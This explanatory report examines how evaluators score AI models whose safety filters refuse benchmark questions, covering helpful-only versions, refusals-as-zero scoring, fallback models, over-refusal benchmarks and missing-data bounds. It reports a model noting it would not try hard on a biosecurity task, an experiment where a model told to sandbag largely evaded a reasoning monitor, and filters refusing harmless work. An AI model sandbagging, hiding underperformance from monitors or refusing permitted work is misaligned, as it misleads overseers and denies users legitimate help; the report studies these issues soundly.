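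These tests carry their own risks. In its evaluation, AISI gave the models internet access to make their conditions closer to those of a real attacker. The models' activity reached GitHub, a public platform, and AISI notified the company before publishing its account. AISI stressed that no model had escaped from a secure test environment. Even so, an evaluator who turns off the safeguards also removes whatever protection they gave to people outside the test, so the test environment has to provide more of it.

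### Versions trained not to refuse

Switching off the filters doesn't remove the refusals that developers train into the model itself. When these would interfere with a test, developers use a "helpful-only" version trained to comply with requests that the ordinary version would decline.

Anthropic chose between the ordinary and helpful-only versions for each test. The ordinary version tended to refuse some of the automated tests about known biological weapons, so Anthropic ran these on a helpful-only version. It also gave a helpful-only version to the experts who probed the model for dangerous biological and chemical abilities. The automated tests related to novel weapons involved tasks such as making predictions about RNA sequences, which the model didn't refuse, so Anthropic could run them on the final Mythos 5.

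A helpful-only version is a slightly different model, which makes the results harder to interpret. The version Anthropic used came from an earlier stage of training than the finished model. Anthropic expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities but did not compare them directly.

OpenAI ran both versions of Astra on some biology tests, and the helpful-only version wasn't always better. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On a test of predicting whether certain bat coronaviruses can enter cells, ordinary Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. If refusals had substantially lowered ordinary Astra's scores, the helpful-only version should have been clearly ahead on both tests. The small differences could be chance or a side effect of the extra training. OpenAI reports the better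 of the two protein results, which is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger.

Even a helpful-only version may hold back. Anthropic used another of its models, Mythos Preview, to search 2,440 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for refusals or deliberate underperformance, including 1,700 from the helpful-only version's biology tests. Researchers then read the nine transcripts that scored above a low threshold for suspicion. In six, the helpful-only version had considered refusing but decided to do the task properly. In two more, it wrote that it didn't intend to try very hard at one part of a biosecurity task. The ninth was harmless because the model had only decided not to use an unfair trick to improve its result.

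Anthropic concluded that this behaviour, found in only nine of 2,440 transcripts, probably had little effect on its risk assessment, partly because the model generally went on to help anyway. However, the method relied on one Claude model to detect hesitation in another, and it would work best when the hesitation appeared in the transcript.

To study sandbagging, in which a model hides its underperformance, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another AI system read Astra's written reasoning to find the questions it had failed on purpose. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of them, whereas it caught nearly all of those failed by the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

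Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging. A wrong answer, like a refusal, therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model can't do a task. It is evidence of inability only if the model was trying, which is becoming harder to confirm for the most capable models.

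### Counting refusals as correct answers

OpenAI also has an easier way to avoid underestimating a model. When it tested whether Astra could help a novice create a known biological threat, it counted every refusal as a correct answer. This gives a score of (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*, where *r* is the share of questions the model refused and *a* is its accuracy on the rest. That is the highest score the model could have got if it had answered every question and its other answers had stayed the same. The original score is close to the lowest it could have got, so the two scores give a range.

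OpenAI compares the results with thresholds based mostly on how well human experts do:

| Test | Original score | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, on published laboratory methods | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench, on unpublished methods | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

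On three of the tests, the scoring of refusals does not change whether Astra exceeds the threshold. Astra was above the threshold on the virology test and TroubleshootingBench even without credit for its refusals, and below it on ProtocolQA even with full credit.

The test of tacit knowledge covers things that people usually learn only by doing the work. Whether Astra meets the expert standard on it depends on how refusals are scored. The original score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60 and the adjusted score to 54, so 16 questions changed from wrong to right, including some that Astra answered only partly for safety reasons. It would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right to meet the standard. Scoring refusals as zero would have placed Astra well below the standard on a test it could quite possibly have passed.

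The adjusted score works well for safety decisions, which should err on the side of caution, but it is a poor measure of progress. If a developer trains the next model to refuse more often, its adjusted score can rise even if the model is no more capable. This happened with Astra, which refused noticeably more than earlier models on some of the tests. OpenAI attributes most of the very large increases in Astra's reported scores to this safety training.

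SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, handled the same problem differently when it tested Astra before release. OpenAI's filters were off, and SecureBio left out the questions the model still refused. It reported 57.8% on VCT, its virology troubleshooting test, which appears to be the same set of questions OpenAI used. OpenAI's system card therefore contains virology scores of 55.78%, 57.8% and 63.11%. The versions of the model may have differed slightly, but much of the variation probably comes from how refusals were counted.

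### What the headline scores describe

Buyers usually see a developer's summary table and not the pages on how each test was run. The main table in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card has a column for each model. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards, to show what the underlying model can do. A note below the table explains that Fable 5's scores reflect its normal safeguards, including fallback to Opus 4.8. In other words, the Mythos column describes the underlying model and the Fable column describes the service. A selection of the rows looks like this:

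| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repair) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 59.0 | – | 49.8 |
| BioMysteryBench, hard questions | 46.1 | – | 40 |
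| FrontierCode, Diamond set (programming) | – | 29.3 | 13.4 |
| OfficeQA Pro (office documents) | – | 57.9 | 48.1 |

The filters usually made little difference where both columns have a score, but many scores are missing. The table gives only Mythos 5's score for Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects, and for BioMysteryBench and two health tests. The biology filter would probably interfere with these tests more than with software repair. A prospective buyer of Fable 5 would find 59.0 for Humanity's Last Exam, which is the score of a model the public can't buy. Artificial Analysis measured 53% on this exam for Fable 5 with fallback. The two organisations may have run the exam differently, so the filters may not account for the whole gap.

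On a benchmark of legal work, the table gives 16.9 for Mythos 5 and 13.3 for Fable 5. Mythos 5 did the public set of tasks, while Fable 5 did a separate set that the benchmark's owner had kept private, so the gap doesn't show that the filters lowered Fable 5's score.

Another test, ProgramBench, has no Fable 5 score. Models must rebuild a program from its compiled form, and Anthropic's cybersecurity filter blocks this kind of work. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, depending on how many attempts it had. Counting refusals as zero would have given Fable 5 a score close to zero, and a with-fallback score would mostly have measured Opus 4.8.

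The system card also confirms the widely repeated figure that Opus 4.8 took over after a safety refusal in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 five attempts at each of 89 tasks, or 445 trials. If it did the same for Fable 5, 93 trials switched models. The 20.9% rate is about four times Anthropic's estimate for everyday sessions, but the test consists entirely of technical work on a command line.

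Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5 on this test. Opus 4.8 on its own scored 5.3 points below Mythos 5, so replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 in a random 20.9% of trials should lower the score by only about 1.1 points. The larger drop may have occurred because the filter selected tasks on which Opus 4.8 is especially weak, or changing models partway through may have hurt performance. It could also be due to chance, because with 445 trials each score has a margin of error of roughly three points in either direction, even if the trials are treated as independent.

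OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra mostly describes the underlying model. OpenAI tested how safely Astra responds to difficult requests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted the model's own behaviour to be good enough. It also left those safeguards out when testing resistance to jailbreaks. The biology results come from ordinary Astra, the helpful-only version or both, and SecureBio worked with the filters off.

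The same is true of the most striking cybersecurity results, in which Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system with almost no human help. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, quotes a description of these as things the model could do "without production safeguards". The results are good evidence for OpenAI's decision to place Astra at its highest level of cybersecurity risk, but poor evidence of what a subscriber could get the model to do, because the company added safeguards to prevent this kind of work.

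### Scores that outsiders cannot check

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that a score taken without filters describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use. A related objection is that if only the developer and its chosen partners can run the unfiltered model, everyone else has to take their word for the results. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about Anthropic's release of Mythos 5, noted that no independent evaluations of the model were available at launch.

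The first objection is right about buyers, who should look at scores for the service. It doesn't apply to someone assessing danger, because thieves, approved partners and the company's own staff may all be able to use a version that the public can't. A score for the underlying model also stays valid for longer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* itself points out that Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time, which could make any score taken with them on out of date.

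The second objection is harder to answer. Outsiders can check some of the results indirectly. Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions where no fallback occurs, and the models' nearly identical SWE-bench scores support this. Anyone with an API account can therefore use Fable 5 to test the underlying model on ordinary programming. But this method fails in biology and cybersecurity, where the filters trigger the fallback and an independent check would be most valuable.

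In those subjects, the public depends on testers who get special access from the developer. AISI tested Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities before release, and SecureBio and the security company Irregular tested Astra. This is better than having only the developer's results, but it is a limited check because the developer decides who gets access and for how long, and many findings first appear as summaries in the developer's system card.

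Special access can also be too brief or incomplete. AISI examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but it had limited time and couldn't complete the tests in which the model carries out long tasks with tools. It also found that OpenAI's API often failed to supply summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80% missing in long cybersecurity simulations. An evaluator in this position may be able to record that a model failed but not see whether it was trying.

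Some evaluators have turned down access because of the conditions attached to it. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those from business customers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, keeps one set of its questions private so that no model can learn the answers in advance. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have left those questions on Anthropic's servers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

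Anthropic wants the records for safety reasons, to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many separate requests. It promised not to train models on the data, to log all staff access to it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Those promises reduce the risk to a private test, but the foundation would still have had to trust another organisation to keep its questions secret, and it couldn't undo a leak. The filters did not cause this gap in the results. ARC Prize's puzzles are not about viruses or software flaws, so Fable 5 might have answered all of them.

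## Counting refusals as zero

Unlike a test with the filters off, counting refusals as zero needs no help from the developer. A simple marking script even does it by default, so some evaluators apply the rule without having chosen it. But there is a serious argument for choosing it:

1. A benchmark score should tell users what they will get from the model.
2. A user whose task the model refuses gets nothing.
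3. A refused task should therefore earn nothing.

The rule also keeps the denominator fixed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents in which every model gets five attempts at each of 100 tasks. The company always divides by 500 and scores errors and missing attempts as zero, so no model can raise its score by skipping hard questions.

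The argument is weakest in the step from its two premises to its conclusion. Most benchmarks also give wrong answers zero, so counting refusals as zero treats a user who got no answer and a user who got a false one as equally badly served. The scores for Claude Fable 5 show that the premises also need qualifying.

### Vals AI's two sets of scores

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the API refused many requests, especially on biology and cybersecurity. The company therefore ran its tests with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. It also worked out what Fable 5 would have scored if every refusal had counted as a failure, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives both results for two of the measures:

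| Measure | Fallback answers counted | Refusals as zero | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 points |
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 points |

Fable 5's fall from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond is too large to be due to chance, because Vals AI gives the higher score a margin of error of only about two points.

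The 37.62 points are the marks that Opus 4.8 earned on the questions Fable 5 refused. In the notation used earlier, they equal *rb*, the refusal rate multiplied by the fallback model's accuracy on the refused questions. That accuracy can't exceed 100%, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It also answered 55.56% of all the questions correctly, so it can't have refused more than the remaining 44.4%.

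These limits also imply that Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered was between 89% and 100%. It was 89% if the model refused 37.6% of the questions, and 100% if it refused 44.4%.

This is a problem for the first premise. Another model could score 55.56% by answering every question and getting almost half of them wrong. Its users would get unreliable answers on every subject, while Fable 5's users would get very good answers on some subjects and none on others. The two models would have the same score and rank, but a physicist should find it easy to choose between them.

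The Vals Index has the opposite problem, because the refusals barely affect it. Counting a refusal as zero can never raise a score, so the index must fall by at least the fall on any one test multiplied by that test's weight. The index fell by only 0.22 points, so GPQA Diamond can make up at most 0.6% of its weight and probably isn't included at all. In an index of ten equally weighted tests that did include it, the loss on GPQA Diamond alone would have lowered Fable 5's score by 3.8 points.

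So the small change in the index mainly shows that the index contains few questions of the kind the filters block. The small change is reassuring for a law firm, and Fable 5 came first on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning. It is no use to a biologist, because Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A score predicts what users will get only if their requests resemble the test's questions. GPQA Diamond is also a poor guide to everyday use, where Anthropic expected the filters to trigger far less often.

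Vals AI announced that Fable 5 ranked first on MMLU Pro and MMMU, two broad academic exams. It also lists both, along with GPQA and Terminal-Bench 2.1, as the tests that the fallback mainly affected. A buyer who saw only the rankings wouldn't know that some of the marks came from Opus 4.8's answers.

### Whether a refusal leaves the user with nothing

The second premise is true of API users who haven't switched on a fallback, but not of people who use Anthropic's own apps. The difference is greatest on ProgramBench, the program-rebuilding test that Fable 5's filters block. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, a review of the launch results, Opus 4.8 scores 79% to 88% on this test, about five points below Mythos 5. If Opus 4.8 did as well when it took over from Fable 5, app users would get most of what the better model could have provided, and a score of zero would badly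 understate what they got.

Users can also create their own fallback by pasting the question into another company's model, which takes a minute for a single question. But when a program processes thousands of documents overnight, one blank result may stop every later step, so a refusal can lose the user more than the blocked task. Zero is a reasonable score between these two cases, but it doesn't exactly measure any user's loss.

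The premise therefore holds if restricted to people who use the released model without a fallback. An evaluator who publishes a refusals-as-zero score should say that the score describes those users' situation.

### Three debugging tasks out of twelve

Counting refusals as zero can change a score sharply when a test has few tasks. In July 2026, after Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 with an extra cybersecurity filter, the model's debugging score on BridgeBench, a set of programming tests run by the company BridgeMind, fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Only 3 of the 12 tasks had reached the model.

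The second figure, 25.9, is slightly too high for a simple refusals-as-zero score. If the 12 tasks have equal weight, each is worth 8.3 points, and three perfect answers give 25.0. The published numbers are compatible with several explanations for the other 0.9 points. The three tasks may count slightly more than the rest, or BridgeMind may have given partial credit for a blocked task. The count of three could also be a rounded average over repeated runs, since 25.9 points is equivalent to 3.1 perfect tasks.

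Whichever is right, the filter is enough to explain the fall. If Fable 5 had debugged exactly as well as before but received only a quarter of the tasks, its expected score would have been a quarter of 86.2, about 21.6. It scored slightly higher than that, so the result is no reason to think that the model itself had become worse at debugging.

BridgeMind had drawn a similar conclusion in April 2026, when it claimed that Anthropic had secretly degraded an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, because the model's rate of invented answers had risen by 98% in a retest. Okoth (2026) reported in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* that critics found the two runs had used different numbers of tasks. The model's results had barely changed on the tasks common to both runs.

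The July figures are similarly weak as a comparison of the model before and after the relaunch, because the earlier score reflects its work on far more tasks. They are better evidence about the filter. A programmer using Fable 5 without a fallback that month would have found that it refused a lot of ordinary debugging. But 12 tasks are too few to estimate how much, and letting one more through could have raised the score by 8 points.

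### Refusals that are correct

All of these examples involve harmless work, where users would have been better off with an answer. Other tests include requests for information that a model shouldn't give a member of the public, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Scoring a refusal of these requests as zero penalises the model for responding correctly.

*Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, from the newsletter tairc, separates four outcomes. A model succeeds when it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. It fails when it complies with a harmful request, which may help a criminal, or refuses a harmless one, which wastes an honest user's time. To tell these outcomes apart, an evaluator has to include both kinds of request in the test and label them before seeing the model's responses.

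Researchers have built several tests this way. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts that resemble them. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process, for instance, sounds dangerous only because of the word "kill". A larger collection, OR-Bench, has 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) focuses on threats to national security and public safety. Experts wrote 500 prompts designed to get harmful help from a model, each with its own four to seven yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. Every harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. For example, the harmful prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a crime, and the harmless one for a historical account of it.

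The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Fortress* page keeps the two kinds of error apart. For the risk score, three language models judge each reply to a harmful prompt, and the score is the average percentage of the listed questions to which most of them answer yes. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Low numbers are better on both. These are some of the results for models from 2024 and 2025:

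| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with extended reasoning | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

If an evaluator used only the harmless prompts and counted refusals as zero, DeepSeek R1 would lose the fewest marks, since it refused about one in 200. It also gave harmful help far more often than the other four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would lose the most marks, although it was the safest of the five.

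Scale AI ranks models by risk and lists the over-refusal score beside the ranking. Artificial Analysis combines both kinds of behaviour into one number, the Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026. The index measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it complies with harmless requests about the same type of harm. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that if only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. The index is therefore a mean of the two rates, weighted towards refusing harmful requests because the harms are so serious.

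A model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful requests and 0% on the harmless ones. Its overall score would depend on how the two were averaged. An ordinary average with equal weights would give it 50%, and one that gave more weight to the harmful requests would give it more. HiveTrace's *Methodology*, which explains a ranking of safety filters, uses a harmonic mean. This stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a filter that blocked everything would score zero.

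Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through the developers' APIs, so a refusal by a classifier counts the same as a refusal written by the model. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety filters. In both cases it aims to reproduce what a motivated attacker could do, and an attacker can download an open-weight model and run it without a filter.

The Safety Index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, in areas such as child safety, self-harm, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Artificial Analysis deliberately leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes the labels more reliable, but most disputed refusals in capability tests don't involve such clear-cut harms. A model could do very well on the index and still refuse harmless requests, such as explaining how a cell divides.

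Questions like that one are easy to classify. The answer is in school textbooks, so refusing to give it protects nobody. Anthropic may have accepted such refusals as part of its safety margin, but the user still has good reason to call them mistakes. An evaluator can measure how common they are by giving a model ordinary exam questions and counting the refusals. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* does this with questions from the academic exam MMLU and uses Opus 4.8 for comparison. It describes its rates as only a snapshot.

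ProgramBench is harder to classify because both security staff studying malicious software and attackers looking for flaws take compiled programs apart. Whether Fable 5 should refuse depends on who is asking, and a benchmark has no real person behind the request. A zero still correctly records that Fable 5 produced no program, but neither a zero nor full marks for refusing would show whether the refusal was right.

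### Partial credit for declining

Even on harmless questions, a refusal may deserve a higher score than a wrong answer. Someone who asks about a drug dose may act on a confident wrong answer, but will look elsewhere if the model refuses.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, currently has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. Its net score adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and stays the same when the model declines to answer. A model can therefore score higher by declining when it is unsure than by guessing.

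The test was designed for abstentions, but a grader would naturally mark an empty reply from a safety filter "not attempted" too, because it also contains no wrong answer. The effect on the net score then depends on how much the model knows about the blocked subject.

Suppose a 100-question test awards one point for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer. A model gets 60 right and 20 wrong on the first 80 questions, which gives it 40 points. The last 20 questions are about viruses, and a filter blocks them all. Each blocked question counts as zero, so the score stays at 40. If the model is good at virology and would have got 16 right and 4 wrong, it would have scored 52 without the filter, so the filter lowered its score by 12 points. If it is bad at virology and would have got 6 right and 14 wrong, it would have scored 32, so the filter raised its score by 8 points.

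In the second case, the model gets credit for caution even though it would have given 14 wrong answers without the filter. It will still give wrong answers on subjects the filter doesn't cover. A neutral mark for a safety refusal makes sense if the score is meant to reflect the damage done by false answers, since the filter prevented them, but not if it is meant to show whether the model abstains on questions it can't answer correctly. An evaluator can serve both purposes by listing safety refusals separately from abstentions.

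Artificial Analysis's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, counts the two parts of AA-Omniscience separately. In version 5.0.1, accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and a measure of how well the model avoids false answers makes up 5%. Accuracy is the proportion of correct answers, so a refusal lowers it as much as a mistake does. Refusals therefore count as zero for two-thirds of the test's weight in the index, although the test is known for rewarding models that decline.

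Artificial Analysis automatically retries a failed request up to 30 times, and its staff then review any question that still has no answer. If every available API for a commercial model blocks a question, the model's score may be lower. The company says this effect is not material.

That is plausible for a model that almost never refuses, but it was true of Fable 5 in June 2026 only because Artificial Analysis ran the model with a fallback. Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of the tasks in the index at that time. If the tasks were weighted equally, counting all of those as zero could have lowered Fable 5's score by up to 8 points.

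### What the rule rewards

If refusals count as zero, a developer can raise a model's score by making its filter block fewer requests. This benefits users if the filter gets better at recognising harmless requests, but it may harm the public if the developer just makes the filter less strict, so that more harmful requests get through too.

An invented example shows how different scores respond to the two changes. A developer tests a filter on 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests. The model behind the filter gets 90% of the harmless tasks right when allowed to answer. The last two columns are averages of the share of harmless requests let through and the share of harmful requests blocked. The 80% weight in the last column is arbitrary.

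| Filter | Harmless requests let through | Harmful requests blocked | Refusals-as-zero score on harmless tasks | Average, equal weights | Average, 80% weight on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 98 | 54 | 79 | 90.4 |
| Less strict | 90 | 80 | 81 | 85 | 82.0 |
| More precise | 90 | 98 | 81 | 94 | 96.4 |

The refusals-as-zero score rises from 54 to 81 in both cases, so it gives the developer no reason to prefer the precise filter. Lowering a filter's threshold usually takes less work than retraining it, so the rule on its own favours the less strict filter. Adding harmful requests to the test helps, but isn't always enough. With equal weights, the less strict filter still scores higher than the original, even though it lets through ten times as many harmful requests. It comes last only in the average that strongly favours blocking harm. This is a good reason for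 Artificial Analysis to weight its Safety Index towards refusals.

Scale AI's results suggest that developers can reduce both kinds of error at once. Claude 4 Opus gave less harmful help than Claude 3.5 Haiku and also refused far fewer harmless prompts. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how to make a filter more precise.

Anthropic's decisions after June 2026 were mostly consistent with the incentive. In July it released Claude Opus 5 with "far more permissive classifiers", according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*. In August it retrained Fable 5's biology filter. In September, *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Fable 5.1 on web programming tasks and noted that it "does security work now".

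None of this shows that benchmark scores were the cause. Customers complain and move to a competitor when they can't get their work done, which would push a developer the same way even if nobody published scores. Opus 5 is also worse than Fable 5 at combining software flaws into an attack, so Anthropic could loosen its filters with less risk.

The July relaunch is evidence that other pressures can matter more to a developer than ranking well. Anthropic added a filter that it knew would block more harmless programming, and it accepted lower scores, evidently because a government had just taken the model off the market. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 lost about 10 points on a software engineering test, even with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked requests.

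A developer could also raise its score under this rule without helping users. The questions in many well-known tests are public, so a developer could train its filter to recognise them and let them through while still blocking similar questions from users. Evaluators can check for this by writing new questions on the same subjects and comparing the refusal rates. They also need to rerun a set of harmful requests whenever the refusals-as-zero score goes up, to check whether the filter has merely become less strict.

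## Leaving refused tasks out of the score

An evaluator who doesn't want to penalise a model for its filter can use the answered-only score, as SecureBio did for GPT-6 Astra on virology. Okonkwo and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 on medical and biological questions in July 2026, and their main finding also depends on using this score. On MedQA, Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions and answered 1,015 of the other 1,051 correctly. It scored 79.7% with refusals counted as zero and 96.6% with refusals left out.

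The higher figure suits someone who already has an answer from the model and wants to know how likely it is to be right. It is less reliable as an estimate of how the model would have done on the whole exam. Let *c* be the accuracy the model would have had on the refused tasks. Without the filter it would have scored (1 − *r*)*a* + *rc*, where *r* is the share of tasks refused and *a* is the answered-only score. The answered-only score therefore differs from the unfiltered score by:

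*a* − [(1 − *r*)*a* + *rc*] = *r*(*a* − *c*)

The answered-only score is too high if the filter removes hard tasks, because *c* is then lower than *a*, and too low if it removes easy ones. The evaluator can't tell which happened from the tested model's results alone, because they include no answers to the refused tasks.

### Eight biomedical tests

Okonkwo and colleagues used four text tests and four image tests. The text tests were MedQA; PubMedQA, in which the model reads the summary of a research paper and answers yes, no or maybe; MedXpertQA, which has specialist examination questions; and RareBench. *RareBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,122 publicly available cases of rare disease, each with a list of symptoms and a confirmed diagnosis. The image tests were a version of MedXpertQA with clinical pictures; VQA-RAD and SLAKE, which use medical scans; and PathVQA, which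 uses images of diseased tissue.

The researchers compared Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and an older OpenAI model, GPT-5. They gave the models no worked examples and no instruction to reason step by step. They asked each question only once, so they couldn't measure how much the refusals would vary between runs.

They marked every reply against a fixed answer key because they didn't trust another language model to do the grading. This makes the marking repeatable, but it can mark correct free-form answers as wrong. In the image tests, a short answer counted as correct if it matched or contained the wording in the key. The key to one SLAKE question was "transverse plane", and Fable 5 got the mark for "axial (transverse) plane". A model that wrote only "axial", which means the same thing, would have lost the mark. GPT-5 scored 5.3% on PathVQA and may have lost some marks because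 of its wording.

Fable 5 refused 8.0% of the MedXpertQA image questions, 12.4% of the MedXpertQA text questions, 17.4% of MedQA, 20.0% of PubMedQA, 41.5% of PathVQA and 99.4% of RareBench. It refused no questions on VQA-RAD or SLAKE. These rates predate the August update. After the update, Anthropic still blocked questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, but it blocked far fewer everyday medical questions.

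### How the filter selects tasks

MedQA divides its questions by the stage of the US licensing examination. Step 1 covers basic science, and the later steps deal more with treating patients. Step 1 questions made up 92.3% of Fable 5's refusals but only 45.1% of the questions it answered. The model refused about 205 of 679 Step 1 questions (30%) and 17 of the other 594 (3%). The pattern was similar on the image version of MedXpertQA, which has its own subject labels. Fable 5 refused 20 of its 70 basic-science questions and 12 of the other 330.

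Later filters were selective too. LatchBio, which runs a set of biology benchmarks, tested Fable 5.1 on the day of its release in September 2026 and found that it almost always refused tasks about pathogens but never refused tasks about laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice. It counted genetic differences against a reference genome, but often refused to interpret what differences in a human genome meant for disease.

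LatchBio also found that Fable 5.1 refused all of its long tasks. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands. A longer task gives a filter more chances to block it. If each step had a 5% chance of being blocked, the model would finish 86% of three-step tasks but only 13% of 40-step tasks. Long tasks are often hard, so leaving refused tasks out of the score on tests like these could easily make the model look better than it is.

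Statisticians have studied the same problem in surveys and experiments with missing data. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets out when a researcher can ignore the cause of the gaps and still reach a correct conclusion. The simplest case is data "missing completely at random", which van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* defines as every case having the same probability of being missing. A filter that blocks 30% of one part of an exam and 3% of the rest doesn't meet this condition. If the filter chose which questions to block at random, the score on the answered questions would be a fair estimate for the whole exam.

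Rubin's "missing at random" condition is weaker. Roughly, the chance that an answer is missing may depend on things the researcher can see, such as the question's subject, but not on the missing answer itself. The evaluator can then calculate accuracy for each subject and combine the results in the proportions of the full exam. Step 1 questions make up 53% of MedQA but 45% of the questions Fable 5 answered. If the model's accuracy differed by five points between Step 1 and the other questions, restoring the original proportions would change its score by only 0.4 points.

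That correction assumes that the Step 1 questions Fable 5 refused were like the 474 it answered. But the filter blocked some Step 1 questions and passed others because of differences that the "Step 1" label doesn't capture. The correction also doesn't work for a subject in which the filter blocked every question.

Data are "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for the observed data. A filter that reads the model's output could cause this if it blocked correct answers more often than confused ones. Seaman, Galati and colleagues found in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (2013) that researchers had used Rubin's term inconsistently, so an evaluator would do better to write the assumption out, for instance "we assume that within each subject, the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused".

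### Bounds that need no assumption

An evaluator who doesn't want to make any such assumption can still calculate the lowest and highest values the average could have, as long as each missing value must lie within a known range. Manski (1988) showed how to do this in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, using a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis as an example. Researchers interviewed 106 men in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 had a home.

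Leaving out the missing men gives a rate of 21 in 64, or 33%. But if none of the 42 missing men had a home, the true rate for the group was 21 in 106, or 20%. If all of them did, it was 63 in 106, or 59%. These bounds always differ by the share of people missing, here about 40 percentage points. Manski thought economists had neglected bounds partly because they were used to looking for a single estimate.

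The lower bound on a benchmark score counts every refusal as zero, and the upper bound counts every refusal as correct, as OpenAI did for Astra. The table gives both bounds as percentages for the six tests on which Fable 5 refused questions, calculated where necessary from the counts in the study.

| Test | Refused | Lower bound | Answered-only | Upper bound | Best rival on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
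| MedQA | 222 of 1,273 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 96.0 (GPT-5) |
| PubMedQA | 200 of 1,000 | 65.0 | 81.3 | 85.0 | 76.6 (Opus 4.6) |
| MedXpertQA, text | 305 of 2,450 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 70.2 | 54.6 (GPT-5) |
| MedXpertQA, images | 32 of 400 | 73.8 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 67.2 (GPT-5) |
| PathVQA | 71 of 171 | 17.0 | 29.3 | 58.5 | 21.6 (Opus 4.8) |
| RareBench, first diagnosis | 1,115 of 1,122 | 0.4 | 66.7 | 99.7 | 27.7 (GPT-5) |

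Fable 5's answered-only score on MedQA, 96.6%, is close to the upper bound, so its score on the full exam could have been much lower but only slightly higher. On RareBench, the bounds are so far apart that the test provides almost no information about the model's diagnostic ability.

RareBench also shows how easily readers can confuse the two scoring rules. Okonkwo and colleagues report that Fable 5 named the correct disease first in 0.36% of cases, which is 4 of all 1,122. The caption to their table wrongly attributes the accuracy figures to the six replies they could score. Accuracy on those six was 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 90% because there were so few replies.

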